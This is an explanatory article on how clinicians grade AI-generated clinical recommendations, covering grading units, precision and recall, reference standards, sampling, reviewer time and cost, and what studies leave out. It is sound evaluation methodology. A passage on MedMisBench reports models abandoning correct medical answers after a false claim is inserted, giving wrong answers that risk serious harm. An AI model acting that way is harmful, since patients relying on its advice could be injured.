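# Expert review of AI-generated clinical recommendations: reviewer time, sampling, and what the reported precision and recall mean

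## What do experts check when they review an AI's clinical recommendations?

In an expert review of AI-generated clinical recommendations, qualified clinicians read and grade the advice an AI system gives about patients. Researchers use these reviews to test a system before anyone relies on it, and health services use them to audit systems already in use. The results are usually a few percentages, mainly precision (the share of the issues the system raised that were right) and recall (the share of the issues it should have raised that it did raise). Clinicians have limited time, so they seldom grade everything, and what they leave ungraded can distort both figures.

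Many of these systems run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned patterns from a large amount of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Given a patient's record and an instruction, it can write a diagnosis, a list of tests or a treatment plan, and the text is just as fluent when the content is wrong.

Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies and sorted the qualities that reviewers graded into 17 dimensions, including accuracy, completeness, clarity, empathy and harm. To assess accuracy, the studies either compared the output with answers that people had labelled as correct or asked reviewers to score it on a rating scale. Precision and recall can be calculated only from the comparison with labelled answers, because an average rating, such as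 four out of five, doesn't provide the counts they require.

### From patient record to grade

In a medication review, a clinician checks everything a patient takes for risks. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an LLM that did these reviews using real patient records from the National Health Service (NHS) in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. Each record contained dated, coded entries for diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory results and hospital episodes, but no free-text clinical notes. Patients had a median of 666 recorded events and a mean of 1,010.

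The researchers turned each record into chronological text and passed it to gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025. The model filled in a form with fixed fields: a narrative summary, a list of issues with the evidence for each, a proposed intervention, a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient needed one, and a probability.

A clinician with expertise in medication safety reviewed each case on two screens. The first showed only the patient's record, and the clinician decided whether it held enough information for a judgement. Data-quality problems removed 23 of the 300 selected patients, leaving 277. The second screen showed the record and the output side by side. The clinician marked each listed issue as right or wrong, noted any issue the output lacked, and graded the intervention. One patient was a 75-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who took methotrexate. The output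 correctly listed her lack of a prescription for folic acid, which doctors usually give alongside methotrexate to limit its side effects. But it omitted another issue, which was that she took omeprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, with no obvious reason for it in her record.

### What counts as one result

How this woman's case is counted depends on what the reviewer grades. A reviewer who grades by patient counts it as a success, because she had a problem and the system flagged her. One who grades the whole output counts it as a failure, because the output was incomplete. If the reviewer grades each recommendation separately, such as advice to start or stop a drug, the case counts as one hit and one omission. A reviewer who checks only the factual claims in the text might find nothing wrong.

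The results of Normand and colleagues depend heavily on whether experts check only that a patient was flagged or that the whole output was right. The system flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem that needed action, but its output was fully right for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Most of the errors were in the details. The system listed the issues correctly and completely for 121 of the 206 patients, mixed right and wrong issues for 57, and listed only correct issues but missed something for 28. The proposed intervention was fully right for only 71 of the 121 patients with a correct and complete list. For example, a 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment was taking amitriptyline, which can worsen confusion. The system recommended stopping it immediately, but she needed to come off it over several weeks.

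Grading each factual claim identifies the factual errors behind a wrong recommendation. For a patient on Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, the output said that the tablets contained the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel and warned of dual therapy. A grade for the recommendation alone would record that the warning was wrong, but not that it came from a mistake about what the tablets contained.

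Other studies have settled on other units:

- For *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), two physicians independently graded 300 whole responses, with three yes-or-no judgements on each.
- Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, counted single errors, 91 of them spread over 40 constructed patient cases.
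- Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, drew 100 prescriptions that contained 270 items to assess.

Counting each intervention as a result, rather than each case, produces more results without adding patients. Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System*, tested breast cancer treatment advice on 396 items, made up of 66 possible interventions for each of six cases. Items from the same case tend to be right or wrong together, so the 396 items carry much less information than 396 separate patients would. Dhiman and colleagues caution that this clustering affects their confidence intervals.

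### Precision, recall and the four outcomes

Whatever the unit, comparing the system's yes-or-no answer with the truth has four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a medication problem.

| | Problem present | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flagged the case | 180 true positives | 120 false positives | 300 |
| System did not flag it | 20 false negatives | 680 true negatives | 700 |
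| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision, which medical papers also call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who had a problem (180 of 300, or 60%). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of patients with a problem whom the system flagged (180 of 200, or 90%). Specificity is the share of patients without a problem whom the system did not flag (680 of 800, or 85%). Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who had no problem (680 of 700, or about 97%).

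In one false positive, or false alarm, from the NHS study, a woman took ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet together. The output flagged this as an accidental duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, but her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet contains. Counting by patient, the clinician found 12 false positives, 206 true positives, 59 true negatives and no false negatives. That gives a precision of 94.5%, a recall of 100% and a specificity of 83.1%.

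True negatives are harder to count among recommendations than among patients, because nobody can list all the bad advice that a system rightly withheld. Dhiman and colleagues addressed this by using a fixed list of 66 interventions and requiring the model to answer yes, no or "not enough information" for each. This made every outcome countable, but about 85% of the correct answers were no. The researchers scored the same answers from their locally run model in two ways. Counting "not enough information" as a no gave an accuracy (the share of all answers that were right) of 83.6% but a recall of only 0.32. Counting it as a yes raised recall to 0.83 and lowered accuracy to 60.1%.

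### Why recall is harder to check than precision

To measure precision in the invented example, a reviewer opens the 300 flagged cases and judges what the system raised. The reviewer can use each warning to see where to look, but judging it may still take some reading. In the NHS study, the system warned that a 95-year-old man was taking two similar blood-pressure drugs, but according to an annotation on the prescription, one was a stand-in until the other came back into stock.

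Recall depends on the 20 missed patients, who are among 700 unflagged ones. A reviewer would have to read 35 of those records, on average, to find one miss, and nothing in the output indicates which part of a record matters. If reviewers check only the flagged cases, they can calculate precision but cannot count the misses. If they also check a few unflagged cases but don't account for the different checking rates in the analysis, they introduce partial verification bias, an error that arises because a case's chance of being checked depended on the system's output.

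*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI* (Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to free text. It counts a claim that the patient's data do not support as an error of precision, and important information in the data that the output leaves out as an error of recall. Developers can link each claim to the note it came from, which makes unsupported claims easier to catch but does not reveal omissions. The only complete check for omissions is to read the patient's full record, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Clinicians do not seem to worry much about omissions. All eight whom the lead author had interviewed so far brought up hallucinations (invented content), but none had thought seriously about omissions until asked.

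To count omissions, an expert can list the separate facts that a perfect answer would contain before looking at the output. Roberts and colleagues call these facts "nuggets". An assessor then ticks off those that appear in the output. This measures recall as well as precision, but it shifts work to the start because somebody has to search the record to write the list.

### What the reviewer compares the output with

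All these figures depend on somebody knowing the right answer. The vocabulary comes from research on medical tests. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* explains that investigators in this field compare a test's results with a reference standard, the judgement or finding they treat as the truth. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the minimum that such studies should report when they evaluate AI systems.

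The reference standard may be fairly reliable for a biopsy result, but for advice it is often someone's opinion. Huang and colleagues used the official answers to a pharmacists' competition, and Dhiman and colleagues used the plans that a hospital's cancer team had agreed. Normand and colleagues first tried, unsuccessfully, to derive a reference standard from the patient records. Patients whose earlier medication review carried a code for "problem found" had 30.8% of their medications changed within three months, compared with 30.2% where the code indicated no problem. They therefore relied on one clinician, who disagreed with established prescribing-safety rules in 22 of the 73 cases that the rules had flagged, but found some other problem in 20 of those 22.

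Such disagreement does not always mean that either side is wrong. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a randomised trial with physicians, notes that diagnosis often has a single right answer, while decisions about treatment and testing often have no single right answer. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning*, cite a Japanese study in which 12 molecular tumour boards, expert groups that match cancer drugs to a tumour's genetic changes, assessed the same 50 simulated cases. On average, their recommendations matched a central consensus 62% of the time, and less often where the evidence was weak. An AI system with the same score on those cases would therefore be hard to call a failure.

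Recommendations also vary between models and between runs of the same model. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, asked six models available in spring 2025 whether a woman with a recently treated bleeding ulcer should restart her anticoagulant before going home. Three recommended restarting and three recommended waiting. Two of the six changed their recommendation in two of five repeat runs. A reviewer who grades one run of such a case is therefore grading only one of the answers the model might have produced.

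A single reference answer can make precision look far worse than it is. In the free-text part of the breast cancer study, only 27% of the interventions that the local model proposed under one prompt matched the team's plan. Experts then judged 78% of the extra suggestions clinically appropriate. Counting those as correct would raise precision to roughly 84%, though both figures are uncertain because there were only six cases. Zhou and colleagues would keep a single reference answer for tasks such as cancer staging or recognising what a guideline recommends, and allow several acceptable answers for open-ended treatment decisions. That seems right, but it takes more work because a reviewer has to judge whether each unexpected suggestion is appropriate.

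### Sampling and the decisions behind a result

Reviewers nearly always grade a sample. In a random sample, cases are selected by chance alone, and every case in the population has a known probability of selection. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from the sample by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The interval for the NHS system's specificity, based on 71 patients, was 72.7% to 90.1%. The interval for its recall of 100%, based on 206 patients, was 98.2% to 100%. These intervals account only for chance differences in which patients are sampled. If the clinician overlooked the same problems as the system, recall would still be 100%, with the same narrow interval. This is a real risk when the reviewer can see the system's output, because of anchoring, the tendency of an answer already seen to influence one's own judgement.

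Before grading starts, the people running a review decide how long a reviewer spends on each case, what is in scope, and which cases to draw. Normand and colleagues had less than a month between fixing their system and losing access to the data, and they chose to have one clinician review many cases rather than several clinicians review a few. Their scope was medication safety in coded records, so a problem visible only in a doctor's free-text notes could not count as a miss. They drew a third of their 300 patients from those who met at least one rule for risky prescribing, who made up about 4% of the 200,000 patients available. The raw percentages therefore describe a group with far more risky prescriptions than an ordinary practice.

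## How much expert time does one case take?

Reviewing one case can involve reading the patient's record and the AI's output, judging each recommendation, checking for anything the output left out, writing down reasons, and settling disagreements with other reviewers. Few studies report how long this takes. Reported times range from about ten minutes for grading a short summary to 16 hours for writing one difficult test case.

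### Which steps take the time

Reviewers need more time to read a longer record and to search it for problems the AI missed, which could be anywhere in it. They also need more time to read the output, judge its recommendations and write their reasons when the output is longer or contains more advice. The time spent settling disagreements depends on how many separate judgements the reviewers made, since they can disagree on each one.

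In practice the steps overlap. A reviewer who studies the record before opening the output, as the clinician in the NHS medication study did, has already done much of the search for omissions. A reviewer who starts with the output may check only the entries relevant to its advice, which is quicker but leaves the rest of the record unread. The reviewer may also have to return to the record to judge a recommendation, for example to find a kidney-function result before accepting a drug dose.

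Reading the patient's record can take most of the reviewer's time, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a reviewer reads 250 words a minute and needs one minute to judge each recommendation and note a reason. A 3,000-word record takes 12 minutes to read. A 300-word output with five recommendations takes just over one minute to read and five to judge, so the whole case takes about 18 minutes. Doubling the length of the output and the number of recommendations adds about six minutes, while doubling the length of the record adds 12. For a patient with a long history, asking the system for shorter answers therefore saves the reviewer little time.

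### How long reviewers have taken

In *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) review how researchers grade medical summaries. They describe expert grading as slow, costly and dependent on training, and consider it impractical for frequent, rapid evaluations. Researchers often make the same complaint without giving numbers. For example, in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) had physicians compare their company's medical models with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They list time and cost among the study's limitations but give no figure for either.

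The clearest measurement comes from *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), a University of Wisconsin study in which seven physicians graded LLM-written summaries of patients' earlier visits. For each patient, the physician read three to five notes with a median total of 2,971 words, then a summary of about 330 words, and scored the summary on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and usefulness. Junior physicians took a median of 10.93 minutes, and the middle half of their times fell between 7.92 and 14.98 minutes. Senior physicians, with at least ten years' experience, were slightly faster, at 9.82 minutes. At these speeds, the 779 evaluations the seven completed would take roughly 140 hours.

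The notes and summary together came to about 3,300 words, so a reviewer who read everything and finished in 11 minutes must have read at least 300 words a minute, even if scoring took no time. Some reviewers probably skimmed. The physicians also disagreed more in their thoroughness scores as the notes got longer. This could mean that they checked different parts of the long records, but it may also be harder to agree on what a summary of a long record should include.

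Many real records are far longer. According to the same study, one in five patients arrives at hospital with a chart of about 206,000 words. At 300 words a minute, reading one would take more than 11 hours. A reviewer with 15 minutes can search only a small part of such a chart for omissions.

Ten minutes is also probably too low for treatment advice. A reviewer can check a summary against the notes, but judging a recommendation also requires deciding what should happen to the patient. Even a single question about a record can take longer than ten minutes. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy* describes a system that searches records for eosinophilic oesophagitis, an allergic inflammation of the gullet. The paper estimates that a trained clinician would need 15 to 20 minutes per record to do the same job by hand, or 250 to 333 hours for 1,000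 patients. These times were not measured, and they don't include grading any AI output.

Croxford also led a study comparing physicians with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs, using the Wisconsin scale. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in healthcare, gives the results. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, took 22 seconds per summary, while the physicians took around ten minutes. It also cost little to run compared with the estimated cost of the physicians' time. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is close to 1 when raters score the same items similarly and close to 0 when their scores have little in common. The ICC between the judge and the physicians was 0.818 (95% confidence interval 0.772 to 0.854), and the median difference between their scores was zero.

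The physicians in the Wisconsin study had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.867. That figure measures the reliability of their averaged scores, so it overstates how reliable one physician would be. ICCs also tend to be higher when the items differ widely in quality, and the researchers had prompted models to put errors into many of the summaries. The judge is clearly fast, but agreement on ratings of summaries is weak evidence that it would catch a dangerous recommendation.

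### Writing the answers first

Clinicians can also do most of their work before grading starts. They write a rubric for each case, listing the criteria a good answer should meet, and a model then applies it to any number of outputs. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test software that turns recorded consultations into chart entries. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases. For each rubric, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five AI-written notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote weighted criteria. A model then used the rubric to score those two notes three times each. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score.

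The clinicians reported 919 hours of work in total. Shah and colleagues put this at 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. Half of the clinicians said they got faster with experience.

The average depends heavily on what is counted. The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which a little over 3,000 passed the test, and the final benchmark used 1,646, two for each case. The 919 hours come to about 9.5 minutes per rubric created, 33.5 minutes per rubric used, or 67 minutes per case in the benchmark. A similar project would need to budget 67 minutes per case, because the rejected and unused rubrics took time too.

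The advantage is that the rubrics are reusable. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of the software, generating ten outputs per case with each, for a total of 57,610. Clinicians would have needed about 9,600 hours to grade them at ten minutes each.

More detailed test cases can take much longer to write. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. A physician took about eight hours to write an easy case, 12 for a medium one and 16 for a hard one, and a second physician spent two to four hours checking each case. Zheng, Li and colleagues put the total cost at around 1.6 million yuan, though only as an order of magnitude. The reported hours add up to between 34,600 and 39,600, which would mean pay of only 40 to 46 yuan an hour. That seems low for hospital physicians, so the hours may be overstated or the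 cost understated.

Adapting existing cases takes less expert time. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 patient conversations and their scoring criteria from HealthBench, an international benchmark, to Japanese medicine. An LLM drafted the changes and a specialist revised them. Two other physicians then checked the criteria and used them to grade one AI response per conversation. The plan was 30 minutes for the specialist and 15 for each of the other two. That is one hour per case, or about 80 hours for the 80 cases they started with. The physicians received about 860,000 yen in total, or 10,750 yen per planned hour. The work went quickly partly because the specialists started from a draft and rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch.

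Those times were planned, and the physicians may have taken longer. Each case had about 13 criteria. In 15 minutes, a reviewer had to approve or correct the wording of each criterion and decide whether the AI response met it. That is about 26 decisions at 35 seconds each, which leaves no time for reading the conversation. The planned hour also excludes the final stage, in which the authors, including physicians, settled the reviewers' disagreements.

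### A worked budget

In this illustrative budget, two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on each of 300 cases, which takes 150 hours. They disagree on a fifth of the cases, and a third clinician settles each of those 60 in ten minutes, which adds ten hours. The other rows of the table change the minutes per review or the number of reviewers but keep the ten minutes per disagreement.

| Plan for 300 cases | Reading and grading | Settling disagreements | Total |
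|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, 15 minutes each | 150 hours | 10 hours | 160 hours |
| Two reviewers, 30 minutes each | 300 hours | 10 hours | 310 hours |
| One reviewer, 15 minutes | 75 hours | none | 75 hours |
| One reviewer, 30 minutes | 150 hours | none | 150 hours |

Doubling the minutes each reviewer spends on a case nearly doubles the total time. Using one reviewer instead of two cuts the total by more than half, because there are no disagreements to settle, but it also removes the evidence of how often clinicians disagree. One reviewer spending 30 minutes takes almost as much total time as two spending 15 minutes each. The longer reading is more likely to find an omission deep in the record, whereas two hurried reviewers may both miss it and appear to agree. The best way to divide a fixed number of hours depends on whether it matters more to catch such omissions or to measure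 disagreement.

Ten hours for settling disagreements is realistic only if reviewers give each case a single verdict. In the Japanese study, two physicians judging whether a response met a criterion agreed 75.6% of the time. They made about a dozen such judgements per case, so they disagreed nearly three times per case on average. If all 300 cases in the illustration took ten minutes to settle, the total would be 50 hours instead of ten, or 100 hours if the two original reviewers met to discuss each case, because both reviewers' time counts.

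The cost depends on who does the review. At the $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues used, the 160-hour plan costs $16,000. *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification*, a liver cancer study that timed an expert board with a stopwatch, uses rates from pay agreements at German university hospitals. These were $0.64 a minute for a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) and $1.03 for an attending physician. At those rates, 160 hours would cost about $6,100 for a resident or $9,900 for an attending physician. These are wage costs, and a hospital that uses its own staff also loses the patient appointments they would otherwise have held.

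Training takes additional time. Before starting, the Wisconsin raters attended a live session built around three example cases, had practice days on which they could ask questions, and then graded three more cases to check that they agreed. In the illustration, a one-hour session and six practice cases would take each reviewer two and a half hours, or five hours in total for a panel of two and 25 for a panel of ten. But each member of the smaller panel would have to grade for 75 hours, nearly two full working weeks, compared with 15 hours each on a panel of ten.

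### Recruitment and drop-out

Large panels are hard to recruit. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, Reis, Albergaria and colleagues (2026) wanted at least 60 Brazilian physicians, nurses and dentists to grade AI-written instructions for taking prescribed medicines. They emailed 1,111 invitations with the support of local health managers. Of the 134 people who consented, 72 completed no evaluation. That left 62 reviewers, 5.6% of those invited and 46% of those who consented.

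The workload was light, with 62 reviewers producing 198 evaluations, or about three each, and 61 of them finished everything the researchers had asked for. Nearly all the drop-out therefore happened before people graded anything, so a long and tiring task can't explain it. At the same rates, a team that needed ten working reviewers would have to send about 180 invitations and get 22 people to consent. Reviewers who are paid, or whom the researchers know personally, may be more reliable than these volunteers, but a team that budgets for everyone who consents could still get less than half the reviewing time it expected and spend hours training people who never grade a case.

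### What self-selection and fatigue do to the grades

Reviewers who finish may grade differently from those who drop out. The Brazilian reviewers rated their own confidence in judging each prescription, and the median was 100 out of 100. Perhaps the prescriptions were routine, or perhaps the less confident people had dropped out. If clinicians who like AI are more likely to finish, they may forgive doubtful recommendations and overlook omissions, which would make both precision and recall look too high. Sceptics who volunteer to expose errors would have the opposite effect. A team can't tell which of these happened from the drop-out rate, but it can get some idea by asking everyone who consents about their specialty, experience and attitude to AI, then comparing those who finish with those who don't.

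Paying a hand-picked panel avoids some of this drop-out, but Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs* that any group of experts is limited in size and variety, so its grades lean towards what that group likes. They add that people tend to prefer longer explanations, so a wordy answer could get a better grade than its advice deserves. Croxford and colleagues warn that a reviewer's background affects how they interpret the grading instructions, especially when those are vague. More reviewers would reduce the influence of any one person's habits, but researchers often develop a grading method for a single project with only one evaluator.

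A small panel may also lack the right expertise. Kocaman and colleagues describe three physicians who graded every task regardless of specialty: a professor of pathophysiology (the study of how disease disrupts the body), a neurologist and a cancer specialist. When comparing two models in specialised areas, the physicians often chose "neutral", which Kocaman and colleagues take as a possible sign of limited expertise. If so, some apparent ties between models came from reviewers who couldn't tell which answer was better.

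Individual reviewers are not fully consistent either. Two weeks after their first grading, the same physicians graded the same questions again without seeing their earlier answers, and about 17% of their labels changed. One physician had an ICC of 0.93 between the two rounds, while the least consistent had an ICC of about 0.60. Fatigue, unclear criteria, or cases that were too close to call may have contributed, but the repeat grading can't separate these causes.

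Fatigue probably affects the search for omissions more than the marking of recommendations. A tired reviewer still has to mark each recommendation on the form, but can cut the search short without the form showing it. The missed omissions aren't counted, so recall looks better than it is. Precision could look higher or lower, depending on whether a tired reviewer tends to accept plausible advice or reject anything that would take effort to check. If two reviewers work through the cases in the same order, both will be most tired on the same cases, and they may agree only because neither looked hard.

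Giving each reviewer the cases in a different random order keeps fatigue from affecting the same cases every time. To measure fatigue, a team can repeat some early cases near the end and compare the two sets of grades, although the reviewer may remember some of them. Repeating cases is particularly useful when one person does all the grading, as in the NHS study, where a single clinician judged 277 cases. At 15 minutes each, those cases would take about 69 hours, and repeating 20 of them would add five.

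## What do studies leave out to make expert review affordable?

Researchers reduce the work of expert review in several ways, and each weakens a different claim. They have reviewers grade fewer cases, fewer AI models or only part of each output. They also leave out languages and specialties that the reviewers don't know, ask each question only once, and give reviewers less information than a treating doctor would have.

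Such limits were already common in 2023. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 papers published between January and September of that year. Of the studies in which medical professionals graded the answers, 64% used 50 or fewer questions, 48% had two reviewers, and 71% did not repeat any measurements.

Panels seem to have grown since then. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, covered 71 studies published up to July 2025. They counted 22 studies (31%) with one or two reviewers, 25 with three to five, and 21 with six or more. In the earlier review, 54% of studies had one or two reviewers, but the two reviews selected studies by different rules, so the comparison is rough. Only eight of the 71 studies (11%) had reviewers judge whether a model's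 answers stayed consistent when it was asked the same question again.

Studies where a model does the grading use fewer experts. According to *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 of 49 such studies used no human expert to check the model's grades, and 21 used one to four.

### Cases

Small question sets are still common because every added question adds work for every reviewer. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, five raters graded six chatbots on 42 questions about diabetic kidney disease. One more question would have required 30 more ratings, because each rater would have had six more answers to grade. But small sets give imprecise estimates. If reviewers grade 50 answers and find 45 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 79% to 96%.

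*CDTD-Agent*, a pilot study of a system for diabetes care, had 30 senior clinicians rate the system's advice for a single patient. Agreement between individual raters varied widely across the eight qualities they scored, with intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) from 0.045 to 0.771. Averaging the 30 ratings gives a more stable assessment of the advice for that patient, but doesn't show how well the system would advise other patients.

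Other studies leave out cases that would take too long to read. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a dermatology system that searches medical texts and cites passages to support its answers. They excluded 249 of 2,207 questions because CORA had cited more than five passages for each. They checked whether this had inflated CORA's accuracy and found that it was right on 89.6% of the excluded questions and 86.4% of the rest. Keeping the excluded questions would have raised its accuracy slightly, to about 86.8%.

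The check is reassuring about CORA's accuracy, but it can't show how physicians would have handled six or more sources, which matters because the study was mainly about how physicians use citations. An earlier cut was much larger. The researchers started with 4,855 questions and kept only the 2,207 for which CORA classified the retrieved evidence as sufficient. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of models therefore applies only when the library contains relevant evidence.

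Studies can also drop cases after reviewers have graded them. In *POET*, Das, Kero and colleagues (2026) asked a model to suggest eligibility criteria for clinical trials, the rules about who can take part. Two clinicians rated how closely each of 200 suggestions matched a criterion from a real trial, on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers kept the 145 suggestions that both clinicians scored the same, and reported that an LLM judge agreed with the clinicians on 112 of those (77%).

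That 77% leaves out the hard-to-score suggestions, the 55 of 200 on which the two clinicians disagreed. The judge could match at most one clinician on each of these, so its average agreement with a single clinician across all 200 must lie between 56%, if it never matched either, and 70%, if it always matched one. The 77% supports the claim that the judge agrees with clinicians on clear-cut suggestions, but not the broader claim that it can stand in for a clinician.

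### Models and repeat runs

A study may test many models automatically and have clinicians review only a few. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abandon a correct medical answer when someone inserts a false claim into the question. The researchers ran its 10,932 questions on 11 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed answers from only three configurations, completing 89 of the 100 tasks in the pool. The researchers chose strong models that patients were likely to encounter, so the panel's findings on harm don't cover the open-weight models or the specialised medical model.

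In 34 of the 89 tasks (38.2%), the panel found that the model had relied on the false claim, given a wrong answer and created a risk of serious harm. This is good evidence that such failures happen, but weaker evidence of how often they happen. Of the 89 answers, 75 (84%) were wrong. On the full benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most easily misled of the three configurations, answered about 70% of questions wrongly when they contained a single false claim. The reviewed tasks therefore seem to include more failures than usual, so 38.2% would be too high a rate for the whole benchmark. The sample also included only five tasks with false numerical thresholds, which were among the most effective kinds of misinformation.

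The dermatology researchers tested CORA with five models but showed physicians only the version built on Llama 4 Scout, which a hospital could run on its own computers. That version got about 13% of the 2,207 questions wrong, compared with 7% for the version built on GPT-5. Physicians using the GPT-5 version would have seen fewer wrong answers, so the study can't show how much that version would have helped or misled them.

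Repeat runs are easy to leave out because the results don't show that they're missing. For *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, ten rheumatology experts graded chatbot advice on pregnancy and family planning for women with inflammatory rheumatic diseases. The researchers asked each question once and note that the study therefore doesn't capture how the answers might vary. This matters for a claim of high safety because, if a model gives unsafe advice in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing it and three runs have a 51% chance.

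Studies can ask each question more than once, but this takes much more reviewer time. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, researchers asked six models 50 questions about oral cancer three times each, which produced 900 answers. Three reviewers each graded every answer, for a total of 2,700 ratings. At two minutes per rating, that would take 90 hours of reviewer time, compared with 30 for a single run.

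A study can save reviewer time by testing repeatability separately, without expert grading. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* had experts grade answers to ten questions about bone stress injuries, then tested repeatability on nine different questions. The second test shows whether the models' answers vary, but not whether the graded answers were typical. Repeating the original ten questions would have shown that, and comparing the new answers with the graded ones would not have required a full second review.

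### Parts of the output

Reviewers may also grade only the beginning of a long output, such as the first three of eight recommendations a system gives each patient. The system tends to list its most obvious advice first, so the early recommendations are right more often than the later ones.

| | Recommendations | Right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three, graded | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Other five, not graded | 500 | 300 | 60% |
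| All eight | 800 | 570 | 71% |

The study would report a precision of 90%, although the true figure for the whole output is 71%. Adding patients would only narrow the confidence interval around 90%.

Recall can be wrong in the opposite direction, coming out too low when researchers count only the first three recommendations for each patient. Suppose the 100 patients needed 700 pieces of advice in total. The full lists contain 570 of these, so recall is 81%. The first three recommendations contain only 270, which gives a recall of 39%.

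With the same number of judgements, reviewers could grade three recommendations picked at random from each patient's eight, and the measured precision would average 71%. Grading the first three is reasonable only if clinicians will see just those three, or if the researchers say clearly that the result applies only to the top of the list.

*POET* provides an example of a truncated list, although an LLM judge did the scoring. The model suggested ten criteria for each gap in a trial's rules, but the main results use only the first. Das and colleagues tested whether it helped to tell the model the missing criterion's category, such as laboratory results. For rare criteria, this hint improved the average total score by 177% when the judge scored only the first suggestion, but by less when it scored the best of the first five or the best of all ten. A clinician who read the whole list would therefore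 gain less from the hint than the main results suggest.

Removing part of an output can also make a comparison fairer. *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* compared the three models' interpretations of blood counts. The researchers deleted DeepSeek R1's visible reasoning because the other two models showed none and reviewers might have recognised the model from it. The grades therefore don't cover the risk that an error in that reasoning could mislead someone who sees it in practice.

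### Languages and specialties

The review of *MedMisBench* left out all 2,197 of its Chinese questions, a fifth of the benchmark, because some reviewers couldn't read Chinese. These were the only questions from a dataset that follows patients through the whole course of their care, so the benchmark's results for that kind of task rely entirely on automatic scoring.

The omission matters more because the panel was also checking whether the questions were sound. In the English tasks, it judged the inserted claim to be clearly false in only 73% of cases. Some of the other claims could have been true in certain settings, so a model that changed its answer was not necessarily wrong. The panel did not check whether the Chinese questions had the same problem, or had it more often.

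Most panels also come from a single specialty, as in 51 of the 71 studies (72%) that Yang and colleagues reviewed. A panel of cardiologists can judge advice about heart failure, but may miss the harm it could do to a patient's kidneys or pregnancy. Results from such a panel are least reliable for patients with several conditions, whose care usually involves several kinds of clinician.

### What reviewers get to see

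Reviewers work faster when researchers show them the correct answer. The *MedMisBench* reviewers saw the option marked correct, the model's choice and the false claim, so they didn't have to solve each case themselves. Their judgements of whether the final answer was right agreed with the automatic scoring in 155 of 158 reviews. High agreement was to be expected, since they could compare the model's choice with the option marked correct. It confirms that the automatic scoring worked, but it is weak evidence that the official answers were medically right.

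In the dermatology study, a model highlighted the relevant sentences in each cited passage, which kept the reading short. The researchers also hid the titles of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation wouldn't influence how physicians judged the text. In everyday work, a physician would usually see the title and might have to find the relevant sentences without help, so the study is weaker evidence of how well physicians check citations there.

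Hiding which model wrote an answer takes little effort and protects against favouritism, but many studies don't do it or don't report it. *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* covers 24 studies. Six fully concealed the source from reviewers, four partly concealed it, and the other 14 either did not conceal it or did not report doing so.

Reviewers usually don't see the patient, which is the most important omission. They read someone else's notes and can't ask the patient questions or examine anything the writer overlooked. A study in Nigeria shows how much this might matter.

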